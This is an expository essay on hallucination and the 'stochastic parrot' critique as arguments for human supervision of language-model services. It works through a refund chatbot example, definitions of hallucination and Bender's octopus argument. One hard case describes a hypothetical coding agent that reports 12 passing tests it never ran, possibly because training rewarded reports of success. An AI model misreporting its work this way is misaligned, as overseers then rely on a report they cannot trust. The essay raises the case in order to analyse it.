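# Hallucination and "stochastic parroting" as barriers to running language models without human supervision

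## How language-model services work, and what it means to run one without supervision

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Companies build such models into chatbots, search tools, coding assistants and customer-service desks. Some of these services now also send email, change records and pay out money. The models sometimes state falsehoods fluently and confidently, an error that researchers call hallucination. Some critics also call the models "stochastic parrots", a phrase that Emily Bender and colleagues coined in 2021 for systems that stitch words together by probability without reference to meaning. Both terms appear in arguments for having a person check what such a service does. The strength of those arguments depends partly on how the models produce text, and partly on what a person could check and when.

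### How a model produces text

A model works on tokens, which are short strings of characters such as a word, part of a word or a number. La Malfa, Petrov and colleagues (2023), in *Language-Models-as-a-Service*, define a language model as a probability distribution over strings of tokens. The model computes this one step at a time. Given all the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the probability of a whole text is the product of the steps:

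$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Suppose an online shop's refund chatbot has written "You can return this item within", and the model gives the next token an 80% chance of being "30", 15% of being "14" and 5% of being "60". Software could always pick the most probable token. According to Russinovich, Salem and colleagues in *The Price of Intelligence*, applications usually sample instead, drawing a token at random in line with the probabilities, to get varied text. With these numbers, one customer in five would read a figure other than 30.

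Operators can adjust these probabilities with a setting called temperature, T, which raises each one to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 0.5 the 80% becomes about 96%, and at T = 2 it falls to about 59%. Other settings exclude unlikely tokens. "Top-k" sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and "top-p" keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p. Setting top-p to 0.9 removes "60" but keeps "14". The service then adds the drawn token to the text, and the model computes the next step from there.

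The probabilities come from training, which starts with pretraining on a very large body of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples, processed over weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model predicts the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the network (its "weights") so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. After training on enough web pages about returning goods within 30 days, the model gives "30" a high probability, whatever this shop's policy is. Russinovich and colleagues point out that a model with billions of weights cannot memorise trillions of tokens, so it holds an imperfect aggregate of them.

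Pretraining yields a "base model", which continues text but works poorly as a shop assistant, so developers train it further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people might compare two replies to an angry customer, and training makes replies like the preferred one more probable. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the tasks have answers that a program can grade, such as the refund due on three items less a 10% restocking fee. Developers also train models to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before answering. All of this training changes the probabilities, sometimes a great deal, but the model still generates its reply token by token.

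### From a model to a service that acts

A model needs other software around it before a customer can use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes the model from the system, which adds things like a chat window, filters and web access. Most shops rent a model rather than train their own. The provider hosts it centrally and charges for access through a web page or programming interface, an arrangement La Malfa and colleagues call language models as a service. The shop can write instructions for the model and add its own checks around it, but typically cannot inspect or alter its internals.

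Many services add retrieval, a technique usually called retrieval-augmented generation. When a customer asks about a broken kettle, the software first searches the shop's documents for the returns policy and places the relevant passage before the question. The model then predicts its reply from text that includes the real policy, which makes it much more likely to give the correct number of days for a return.

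An agent is a language model that takes a series of actions with tools. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes it as a model, a set of tools and some instructions, run in a loop until the model gives a final answer, an error occurs or the agent reaches a maximum number of turns. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of an agent that files receipts from a business trip. The expenses system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent has no record of the cap, so it might pause to ask whether to fetch the company's policy before trying again.

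A refund agent would look up the order, read the policy, decide whether the claim qualifies and call a payment function. Without supervision, it could misread the policy and send the money before anyone noticed the mistake. If a plain chatbot misstated the policy, somebody would still have to act on the mistake before any money was sent.

### Degrees of supervision

Running a language-model service without supervision means that no person reviews an output before it takes effect. Unsupervised learning is a separate concept that means training on data nobody has labelled with right answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a theoretical paper on the causes of false outputs, uses "unsupervised learning" in this training sense, for density estimation and self-supervised learning, which include next-token pretraining. "Supervised fine-tuning" also describes a kind of training, namely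 further training on chosen examples. A model trained by either method can run with or without human review.

The people who build and run a service decide how much supervision it gets. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can set an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. A very capable agent that must ask before each action, for example, has little autonomy. They rank five roles for the user, from operator (who does the planning and calls on the agent for help) through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. Their scale needs one adjustment for the refund chatbot, because its user is a customer who wants the money. The useful reviewer there is someone on the shop's staff.

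The strictest arrangement requires approval beforehand, so if the chatbot proposes a £40 refund, no money moves until an employee agrees. The shop can also require approval only for the outputs that matter most. OpenAI suggests rating each tool as low, medium or high risk, by criteria that include reversibility and financial impact. It lists large refunds among the actions that should trigger human oversight "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". Anthropic lets users of its Claude models mark each kind of action as always allowed, needing approval or blocked. In Claude Code, its programming agent, users can approve a whole plan instead of every step. If a shop requires approval only for refunds above £100, its chatbot issues the rest without supervision.

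Under live watching, the chatbot acts without asking while an employee follows along and can step in. How much this helps depends on timing and on what the employee is able to do. A chat reply arrives in seconds, so the customer may well read a mistake before the employee can step in, but a payment that sits in a queue for an hour leaves time to cancel it. The observer in Feng and colleagues' scheme has activity logs and an emergency off-switch but cannot correct an individual decision.

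A later audit looks at a sample of what has already happened. If the chatbot issues 1,000 refunds a day, 20 of them wrong, and an auditor reads a random 50, the auditor will see one wrong refund a day on average, and none on roughly one day in three. Over a few weeks, this is a decent way to discover that the chatbot keeps misreading the rule on sale items. But an audit cannot prevent an individual wrong refund, which takes effect before anyone looks, so a service with only an audit still counts as unsupervised.

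If no one supervises the chatbot at all, the shop learns of errors from complaints and from its accounts. It may not find out about customers who gave up after the chatbot wrongly refused them.

Restricting the tools is a separate measure from any of these. A chatbot that can quote the returns policy but has no access to payments can do less damage, regardless of how closely anyone supervises it. Feng and colleagues call this dimension agency and distinguish it from autonomy.

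Real services mix these arrangements, and the mix is shifting. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covered 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from its customers' software. A Claude model classified 73% of them as having a human in the loop in some way and 0.8% as irreversible. In Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, compared with more than 40% for those with 750. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers, which suggests a move from approving actions beforehand to watching them live. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most plans have started in a mode where software, not the user, checks each action, as Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains. However good that check is, it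 is not supervision, because no person reviews the actions. Anthropic still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

### Li's pairing of the two terms

Zihao Li, a legal scholar at the University of Glasgow and Stanford Law School, discussed hallucination and stochastic parrots together in a February 2023 preprint, *The Dark Side of ChatGPT*. The journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it later that year as a two-page correspondence, *Why the European AI Act transparency obligation is insufficient* (2023). Li criticized the European Union's draft AI Act. If the law treated language models as ordinary chatbots, providers would only have to disclose that an AI had generated the answer. Li thought this would not address the problem, because knowing that a machine wrote an answer does not help anyone tell whether it is true.

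Li holds that models hallucinate when they generate text "based on their internal logic or patterns, rather than the true context", which leads to confident but unjustified responses. Li calls models stochastic parrots because they "repeat training data or its patterns, rather than actual understanding or reasoning". Li uses both terms to explain a fault, and gives the example of ChatGPT listing academic reading that does not exist. Other writers more often use "hallucination" to mean the false output itself.

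They are meant to explain why the output is "unverified", which the preprint calls a "potentially fatal flaw". Li argues that a model reuses and recombines its training data without regard to whether the result is authentic, and that even trustworthy data can become untrustworthy this way, because trustworthiness depends on context. In the refund chatbot example, one page of the shop's website correctly states that customers may return opened electronics within 30 days, and another correctly states that sale items can only be exchanged. A reply that promises a refund on an opened sale item within 30 days draws on two true sentences but is false. Li grants that most answers are true and of high quality, yet describes their content as "fictional" and "made-up". These statements are consistent only if "made-up" means that the model produced the answer without checking it against the world, not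 that the answer is false.

Li then argues that better accuracy alone will not solve the problem and may make it worse. The more accurate a model is, the more its users rely on it and the less they verify, so the remaining errors do more harm, especially in healthcare and law. In a hypothetical example, a model is wrong in 10% of answers, and users check 80% of all answers and catch every error in those they check. They then miss 20 errors in every 1,000 answers. If the error rate falls to 4% but users check only 25% of answers, they miss 30. If the error rate falls to 1%, they miss only 10 even if they check nothing. Whether better accuracy reduces harm therefore depends on how fast checking declines as accuracy improves, and on how much damage each remaining error does.

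Li, Yi and Chen (2025) later developed the idea in *Beyond Accuracy*, calling it the "accuracy paradox". They criticize regulators and companies that treat accuracy as the main measure of safety, because a system that sounds more authoritative can amplify blind trust and weaken other checks. They do not object to developers pursuing better accuracy.

### The argument in four premises

The checker in Li's correspondence is the user. Li wants models to remind people to verify answers, and to refuse medical and legal questions and point to authoritative sources instead. Li does not ask for the shop to put an employee between the chatbot and the customer. That further step is common elsewhere, often in a very short form. *Logical Discrete Graphical Models Must Supplement Large Language Models for Information Synthesis* (2024), for instance, goes straight from the fact that models hallucinate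 to the need for users to double-check all output. Spelled out, the argument for human supervision has four premises:

1. Models produce false outputs at a rate that matters.
2. Neither the model nor other software reliably flags them.
3. In many services an uncaught error costs more than review.
4. Human review catches enough errors to be worth having.

The conclusion is that such services need human supervision.

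Each premise has its advocates. On the error rate, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded in February that current techniques reduce failures, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require. On flagging, it says developers often cannot anticipate specific failures or demonstrate that they will not occur. On the harm errors cause, it argues that agents can do more damage than chatbots because people have fewer chances to intervene. Russinovich and colleagues call human review one of the most reliable ways to catch hallucinations in critical applications, though they say its limits include fatigue and automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

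The four premises work together, and simple arithmetic shows how. Let *e* be the error rate, *s* the share of errors that software already catches, *c* the share of the remaining errors that a human reviewer catches, *L* the loss from an uncaught error and *r* the cost of reviewing one output. On financial grounds alone, reviewing every output pays when

$$e\,(1-s)\,c\,L>r$$

Suppose 2% of the shop's refunds are wrong, software catches none of them, an employee would catch 70%, and the shop loses £40 on each uncaught error. Review then saves an average of 56p per refund, so it is just worth doing if it costs 50p. If software catches half the errors first, the saving drops to 28p and review costs more than it saves. If the refunds are £400 instead, with the same software, the saving is £2.80 and review is worth doing again.

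In the example, the shop pays to review every refund but saves money only on the wrong ones. Without the software, the employee reads about 71 refunds for each error caught. The premise about cost therefore holds only if an uncaught error costs more than about 71 reviews, not just more than one.

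## What counts as a hallucination

The argument for supervision assumes that models produce false outputs often enough to matter. Any measured rate depends on what researchers count as a hallucination, and they do not agree. Some count only false statements, while others count anything that goes beyond a given document, even if it is true. The disagreement goes back to the tasks for which researchers first adopted the word.

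### From invented pixels to false statements

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces the term "hallucination" to computer vision, where it first described something useful. In work by Baker and Kanade in 2000 on sharpening low-resolution images, software filled in detail that the original picture lacked. Later vision researchers used the word for a fault, such as a captioning system describing an object that was not in the picture. *An Audit on the Perspectives and Challenges of Hallucinations in NLP* (Narayanan Venkit, Chakravorti and colleagues, 2024), a review of how researchers in natural language processing (NLP) use the term, reports that the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy applied it to text in a 2015 blog post about a neural network that generated nonexistent web addresses.

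In machine translation research, "hallucination" had a narrow meaning. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, used it for translations "completely untethered from the source material". An example would be a sentence about a bookshop translated as a fluent sentence about the weather. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, likewise placed hallucinations at the extreme end of translation faults. In this usage, one wrong date in a translation was a mistake but did not make the translation a hallucination.

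Research on summarization greatly broadened what counts as a hallucination. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) count a summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacks support in the source document. They collected five one-sentence summaries of each of 500 BBC articles, four written by software and one by the journalist. Three trained annotators then marked whatever the article did not support. More than 70% of the summaries contained hallucinations, and over 90% of the additions from outside the article were wrong. The definition is still in use, although the systems they tested are long obsolete.

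Oddly, a correct statement can count as a hallucination under this definition. One of the articles was about the London mayoral election and never gave the year. The journalist's summary and one of the machine summaries both included "2016", which was correct but counted as a hallucination because it wasn't in the article. Maynez and colleagues called this a "factual hallucination" and thought such additions acceptable where they improve the summary.

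In a 2022 survey, Ji and colleagues defined hallucination as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", which they called the most inclusive and standard definition. It works well for a summary or a translation, but a person who asks a chatbot a question often provides no source. The survey notes that research on question answering handles this by treating knowledge of the world as the source, in which case "unfaithful" means "false".

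After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the newer meaning spread well beyond computer science. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024) wrote in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* that the hallucinations of general-purpose models are mostly factual errors. They replaced the older categories with "factuality hallucination" and "faithfulness hallucination". The older meaning survives in the second category. Both categories matter to a shop that gives its chatbot a returns policy to work from.

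### Faithful but false, true but unsupported

Faithfulness is agreement with a given source text, and factuality is agreement with the facts of the world. An output can have either without the other. Suppose a customer emails the shop: "I bought the kettle on 3 May and it stopped working after a week." The customer has mistyped the date. The order record shows a purchase on 13 May, for £40. A model summarizes the email for the staff, and it might produce either of these:

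- "The customer bought a kettle on 3 May and it failed after a week." This is faithful to the email but false.
- "The customer paid £40 for a kettle and it failed after a week." This is true, but nothing in the email supports the price.

An employee who checks the summaries against the email will pass the wrong date and object to the correct price, while one who checks them against the order record will do the opposite. The errors a reviewer catches therefore depend on the source they check against, however careful they are.

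Researchers also distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic hallucination. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. In an example from Ji and colleagues, an article says the US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but its summary says 2021. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that the source neither supports nor contradicts. Another summary of the same article says China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, although the article does not mention China.

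"Intrinsic" and "extrinsic" describe how a statement relates to the source, not whether it is false or doubtful. The £40 is extrinsic but true. If the model silently corrected the customer's date to 13 May, the new date would be right, but it would still be an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the email.

Definitions of "extrinsic" also differ. Ji and colleagues consider only whether the source can confirm the statement. Huang and colleagues, in describing the older categories, require that neither the source nor any external knowledge base can confirm it, so the £40 no longer qualifies, because the order record confirms it. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, uses "extrinsic" for output that is inconsistent with the training data or with reality. Under that definition, a true statement about the price is not a hallucination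 of any kind. A reader who sees "30% extrinsic hallucinations" in a paper has to find out which definition the paper uses before drawing any conclusion about reliability.

The faithfulness definition also covers some cases that few people outside the field would call hallucinations. Ji and colleagues include a model reciting a real person's phone number from its training data, because the number is not in the text the model was given to work from. Huang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and gets the reply that it is Paris. They class this true reply as a faithfulness hallucination because the user did not ask for it.

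### How loosely papers use the term

*AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024) searched 14 databases for work published between January 2013 and October 2023. It found 333 records that defined hallucination, but the definitions were inconsistent and some contradicted each other.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues looked more closely at a smaller set, 103 NLP papers with a substantial focus on hallucination. Only 44 of them defined the word, and only 29 adhered to an established framework. The reviewers counted 31 different conceptions of it. Yet 87 of the papers set out to measure hallucination, so at least 43 did so without defining it. The review stops in March 2024, but many of the familiar claims about how often models hallucinate date from the years it covers, and any two of those claims may measure different things.

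### Liu and colleagues' unified definition

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, try to bring the competing usages under one definition, which they first circulated in December 2025. They define hallucination as an inaccurate internal model of the world that becomes visible to the user in the output. Anyone who applies the definition must first state three things:

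- The reference world, *W*, is whatever settles what is true. It could be a document, a database, the current state of a web page or a body of real-world facts.
- The view is the part of that world that the model could see when it produced the output.
- The conflict policy, *P*, determines which source wins when two of them disagree.

An evaluator then breaks the output *y* into separate claims, *C(y)*. A truth function, *T*, labels each claim *c* as true, false or unknown, given the input *x*. The definition is

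$$y \text{ hallucinates} \iff \exists\, c \in C(y) \text{ such that } T_{W,P}(x,c)=\text{false}$$

An output counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false in the reference world. The summary with "3 May" is a hallucination if the reference world is the order record, but not if it is the customer's email. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user shows a model a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and then asks where he lives. The model answers that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. This answer is correct in the real world but is a hallucination when measured against the passage.

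This scheme is useful because it requires people to name the reference world they are comparing the output with. Customers learn very little from an advertisement of "40% fewer hallucinations" if the company doesn't name that world.

Liu and colleagues also want to exclude two kinds of error from hallucination. In a planning error, the model has the facts right but chooses a poor action. In an incentive or reward error, the model may be uncertain but has learned in training to answer confidently anyway.

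The first exclusion mostly works. A refund agent that reads an order correctly but pays it back in three instalments, with three bank fees, has planned badly without asserting anything false. Actions are harder to classify than sentences, though, because an evaluator has to decide what claim an action implies. Liu and colleagues give the example of an agent that tries to click a "Submit" button on a page that has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". They reasonably infer the claim that a Submit button exists. But if a refund agent pays out £60 for a £40 kettle without comment, it may have misread the price or planned badly, and an evaluator can't tell which from the payment alone.

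The second exclusion conflicts with the definition itself, because the formula compares the output with the reference world and includes nothing about what the model internally represents. If a model confidently states a two-year warranty and the true figure is one year, that is a hallucination under the formula, whether the cause was a wrong internal picture or a habit of bluffing. Liu and colleagues accept that a model with a very good internal picture can still hallucinate if it sounds more certain than its partial information allows. An evaluator applying the exclusion would have to establish what the model represented internally, which a shop that rents its model usually cannot inspect. The exclusion would also remove errors that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* treats as central, the guesses that training and testing reward. The formula is the better guide for decisions about supervision,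 because the customer is told the wrong warranty whatever the cause.

The definition also does not quite cover the older ones, although its designers say it does. It does not count a claim labelled "unknown" as a hallucination. Ji and colleagues class the sentence about Chinese vaccine trials as an extrinsic hallucination, but the article does not mention China, so under this definition the sentence is unknown rather than false. An evaluator can fix this by treating the article as a complete account, so that anything missing from it is false, or by reading the summary as claiming "the article says this". Both fixes are sensible, but the evaluator has to choose one. Contradictions cause a similar problem. *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* (Reiter, 2025) cites a medical summary that reports both no family history of bowel issues and a father with colon cancer. If the reference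 world settles neither claim, the formula labels both unknown and finds no hallucination, although one of them must be false.

An output counts as a hallucination if it contains even one false claim, so long outputs count as hallucinations more often than short ones with the same error rate per claim. If each claim has an independent 1% chance of being false, about 18% of outputs with 20 claims will contain a false one, compared with 1% of outputs with a single claim. Liu and colleagues let the test's designer decide how to split text into claims, so a rate per output and a rate per claim can differ by a factor of 18 and both be correct.

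Reiter objects to yes-or-no labels more generally. In notes from a medical consultation, wrongly stating that the patient was vomiting could lead to the wrong care, while the same mistake about the patient's wife probably would not. A system that hallucinates more can therefore be safer if fewer of its hallucinations do harm. Reiter also wants to count statements that are literally true but misleading. One sports report said that Marc Gasol led the Grizzlies with 18 points and that Isaiah Thomas "added" 15, which implied that they were teammates, although Thomas scored his 15 points for the other team.

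### Rival words

Some writers would drop the word "hallucination." Maleki and colleagues relay two objections that Østergaard and a co-author raised in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. First, a hallucination is a perception without a stimulus, but a language model has no senses, and its errors come from data and prompts. Second, the metaphor adds to the stigma of mental illness, particularly schizophrenia, by linking one of its symptoms to a fault in machines. Ji and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that a hallucination feels real to the person who has it, and hallucinated text likewise looks real at first glance. That similarity explains the metaphor's appeal but doesn't address either objection.

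"Confabulation" is the most common alternative. In medicine it means filling gaps in memory with invented material, without intending to deceive, which is closer to what a model does when it supplies a warranty period it was never given. But as Maleki and colleagues point out, this word is also associated with mental health conditions, so it does little to reduce stigma. It also fits badly when nothing was missing, as when a model is given the order record and copies 13 May as 3 May.

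Maleki and colleagues prefer "fact fabrication", which avoids the clinical associations. The term fits an invented court case or academic reference, but it fits the miscopied date no better than "confabulation" does. In everyday English, fabricating evidence also usually implies an intent to deceive. They also recommend "stochastic parroting" to describe why models fabricate, and their table of alternatives includes a definition that matches Li's account of stochastic parrots almost word for word. But the process this term describes also produces the model's correct answers, so the term cannot replace one for an error.

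*ChatGPT is bullshit* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024) argues that when language models produce falsehoods they are bullshitting, not lying or hallucinating. The term comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, for whom a liar misrepresents the facts, or what he believes about them, while a bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to. Frankfurt also wrote that "bullshit need not be false", a remark quoted in Language Log's post, also titled *ChatGPT is bullshit*. Hicks and colleagues apply the term because the models cannot be concerned with truth and their designers built them to produce text that looks as if it could be true. They distinguish two kinds of bullshitter and hold that the models are clearly at least one of them. They think the choice of word matters in practice because descriptions of a technology influence what policymakers and the public expect it to do.

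Springer Nature Communities' *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects that Frankfurt was describing agents, and that a language model is not an agent in his sense because it has no purpose of its own to misrepresent. Hicks and colleagues can reply that indifference to truth is enough and requires no intention. But even if a model is indifferent to the truth, its output can match it closely, because developers also train models on tasks with checkable answers.

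The term "bullshit" has a more practical drawback for deciding how much supervision a model needs. It applies to every output, including true answers, so it doesn't distinguish a refund chatbot that is wrong once in ten replies from one that is wrong once in ten thousand, even though the first needs much more checking. The term is still a useful reminder that a correct answer is not evidence that anything checked it.

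The term "hallucination" will probably stay in use. Maleki and colleagues note that it became a word of the year for 2023 and that Dictionary.com recorded a 46% rise in searches for it. Liu and colleagues consider banning it unrealistic.

### Six hard cases

For someone running a service, a workable definition combines the word's two historical senses. A hallucination is fluent output that is false, or unsupported by the source it should be based on, but presented as if it were reliable. The definitions disagree on six awkward cases.

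A reply that repeats an outdated fact counts as a hallucination because it is false, even if it is faithful to its source. For example, if a shop cut its return period from 30 days to 14 last week but the search software still retrieves the old page, the chatbot will tell a customer 30 days. Cossio puts such errors in a separate category, "temporal disorientation". Liu and colleagues say that a reference world usually needs a version, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia from a particular day. The chatbot's reply is correct according to a snapshot from last month. Using that snapshot is fair to the model, but the customer still gets the wrong return period.

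Suppose a customer asks how long the warranty on a kettle lasts. The documents don't say, but the chatbot answers "two years", which happens to be right. This counts as a hallucination if the test is whether the documents support the answer, but not if the test is whether the answer is true. Philosophers use the term "veridical hallucination" for a similar case in people, where someone hallucinates and the experience happens to be accurate. The case for counting lucky guesses as hallucinations is that they come from the same behaviour as unlucky ones. If the chatbot guesses "two years" for 100 products and is right about 70, a test of truth finds 30 errors and a test of support finds 100. The 30 errors are the damage so far, while the 100 unsupported answers show how often the chatbot answers without a basis, which is useful to know before the shop adds products with a one-year warranty.

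Fiction written on request does not count as hallucination. If a customer asks for a poem about a kettle that emigrates to Norway, the poem will contain many false sentences, but none of them is a factual claim. Maynez and colleagues remark that open-ended writing requires a model to hallucinate. The exemption depends on what people do with the text afterwards. If a shop asks for an imaginary customer review as a sample and then publishes it as real, the text becomes a false statement, but the model did what it was asked and the shop is responsible for the deception.

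Huang and colleagues count some arithmetic slips as hallucinations. In their example, a model solving 2*x* + 3 = 11 correctly reaches 2*x* = 8, then concludes that *x* = 3. They classify this as a logical inconsistency, a type of faithfulness error, because the answer conflicts with the model's own earlier step. Many people would call it a mistake. If the refund chatbot deducts a 10% restocking fee from £60 and announces a refund of £56 instead of £54, the figure counts as a hallucination both because it is false and because it conflicts with the policy the chatbot was applying. Including such cases makes "hallucination" mean little more than "error in fluent text". This makes the term less useful to researchers looking for causes, but the shop loses £2 whichever term is used.

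A chatbot can cite a real source that does not support its claim. For example, the chatbot says that kettles are exempt from the restocking fee and cites section 4 of the returns policy, which is actually about delivery. If the exemption is real but appears in a document the chatbot did not retrieve, every explicit statement is true, and a program that checks whether cited sections exist will find nothing wrong. The implied claim that section 4 contains the exemption is still false. Liu and colleagues' definition covers this error only if the evaluator thinks to include implied claims. Reiter's rule covers it directly because it counts anything that leads the reader to believe something untrue. Checking whether the cited source supports the claim also catches the error, provided that somebody reads section 4.

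*An agent reporting a test it never ran.* The shop's programming agent updates the refund form and reports that all 12 tests passed, but the log of its actions contains no test. Under Liu and colleagues' formula this is a hallucination, because the report contradicts the reference world, which here is the log. It might not count under their exclusion of reward errors if the agent learned in training that reports of success score well. The report is false even if the form works and would have passed, because it is a claim about what the agent did. Such cases matter more than their share of outputs suggests, because people rely on the report instead of checking the work themselves, and someone who reviews only the report can't catch the error.

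### One set of outputs, several rates

Suppose the shop's models produce ten outputs in an hour. Four are ordinary correct answers that the documents support, and the other six are the hard cases. The table shows how many of the ten are hallucinations under each of five definitions. The columns for contradicted and false outputs are based only on the main claim in each output.

| Output | Contradicted by its source | Unsupported by its source | False | Misleading to the reader | False or unsupported |
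|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four ordinary correct answers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Poem about a kettle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Outdated return period | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lucky guess about a warranty | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Arithmetic slip | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Real citation, wrong section | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Test that never ran | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Rate** | **20%** | **40%** | **30%** | **40%** | **50%** |

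The hallucination rate for the same outputs ranges from 20% to 50%, depending on the definition. Liu and colleagues' formula gives 20% if the reference world is the material each model had to work from, and 30% if it is the actual state of affairs. Maynez and colleagues' test of support and Reiter's test of misleading statements both give 40%, but they flag different outputs. The test of support flags the lucky guess but not the outdated return period, while Reiter's test does the reverse.

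The shop should choose a definition that fits its purpose, which may not be the strictest one. To work out whether human review pays for itself, it needs the share of outputs that cause a loss. The share of false and misleading statements comes closest to that, and it excludes the lucky guess, which costs the shop nothing today. To find out whether the chatbot can handle new products, the shop needs the share of answers that lack support, which includes the lucky guess. If an employee compares each reply with the retrieved documents, the outdated return period will pass every time, because the reply matches the document.

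## What "stochastic parrot" means, and which of its claims bear on reliability

The phrase "stochastic parrot" originally meant something other than word-for-word repetition, and writers have since used it for at least four different claims about language models. Some of these claims, if true, would make it risky to run a service without supervision, while others have little to do with how often a service is wrong.

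### The 2021 passage

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" late in the text. The paper is mostly about the problems with making language models ever larger, such as their energy use and the biases in the web pages they learn from. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote it with Angelina McMillan-Major and with Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led an AI ethics team at Google at the time.

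Bender and colleagues point out that readers work out what a text means partly by guessing at the writer's beliefs and intentions, even when they know nothing about the writer or there is no writer. In an example the paper reprints, researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-3 the start of a question-and-answer text about a Russian mercenary group, and it continued with a detailed life story of the group's leader. Bender and colleagues call such text only "seemingly coherent", because the reader supplies the intention behind it. In their view, a model produces text without any intent to communicate or any picture of the world or the reader. They conclude that a language model is a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, based on how likely they are to go together, "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". "Stochastic" means random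 in line with a probability distribution, like the refund chatbot's draw between "30", "14" and "60".

In a footnote, Bender and colleagues deny that steering a model towards a style or topic amounts to communicative intent. On this view, a shop that instructs its chatbot to be polite and to talk only about returns has not given it such an intent. Their test is whether the system, or the organisation deploying it, has "accountability for the truth of the utterances produced". When they summarise the risks, they connect them to the fact that synthetic text can enter a conversation with nobody accountable for it. So the phrase "stochastic parrot" came with a claim about responsibility from the start, as well as one about meaning. If the shop takes responsibility for the truth of every figure its chatbot gives, it passes the test, although nothing inside the model has changed.

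One of the harms described in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" came from machine translation. A Palestinian man wrote "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, the software translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. The translation was fluent, so a reader who knew no Arabic had no way to notice that it differed from what the man meant.

In an interview published in *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), Bender recalls feeling "on thin ice" with this part of the paper. In late 2020, developers mostly used language models as components, for instance to choose the most likely of several possible transcriptions of a recording. In that case, the information came from the speaker. Few people were yet using a model itself as a source of information, the way a customer uses the refund chatbot.

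### The octopus argument

The words "without any reference to meaning" rest on an earlier argument. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, set out to show that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) They call the observable side of language its form, which includes marks on a page and movements of the mouth. Meaning, in their definition, connects form to something outside language. They write it as a relation

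$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

in which *E* is the set of expressions and *I* the set of communicative intents, the things people use expressions to get across. A customer's message "It's still under warranty, isn't it?" is an expression, and the intent behind it is probably to get a free repair. Understanding means working back from the expression to the intent. Bender and Koller also define a second relation, between expressions and their standard meanings, which people can test for truth against a model of the world. They think text alone is not enough to learn that one either.

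The argument has three premises:

1. Meaning connects linguistic forms to something outside language.
2. A language model learns only from forms, because its one training task is to predict strings of text.
3. Forms alone do not hold enough information to recover the connection.

It follows that a language model cannot learn meaning, and that more text will not help.

Bender and Koller support the premise about forms alone with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies from statistical patterns. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. This works for small talk. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, O doesn't know what a coconut is, but it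 sends "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to answer similar messages that way, and A is satisfied. Then a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and O can't give a useful answer. When Bender and Koller put much the same question to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

Current chatbots answer the bear question sensibly. Either this counts against the premise, or the test was too easy, since the web has plenty of advice about bears.

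A variant of the argument that uses computer code has a more serious problem. Bender and Koller imagine a model that trains on all the Java programs on the code-sharing site GitHub and is then asked to predict a program's output. They expect it to fail, because the text of a program does not include what happens when somebody runs it. Colleagues pointed out that GitHub is full of unit tests, short pieces of code that state the correct output for a given input. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could get some meaning from these if its developers equip it to recognise them, but they class this as partial grounding rather than pure form. This is a large concession, because the web also contains similar text, such as exam papers with answers and complaints followed by the shop's reply. Either such text counts as grounding, and models do not learn only from form, or it counts as form, and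 it becomes harder to believe that form holds too little information.

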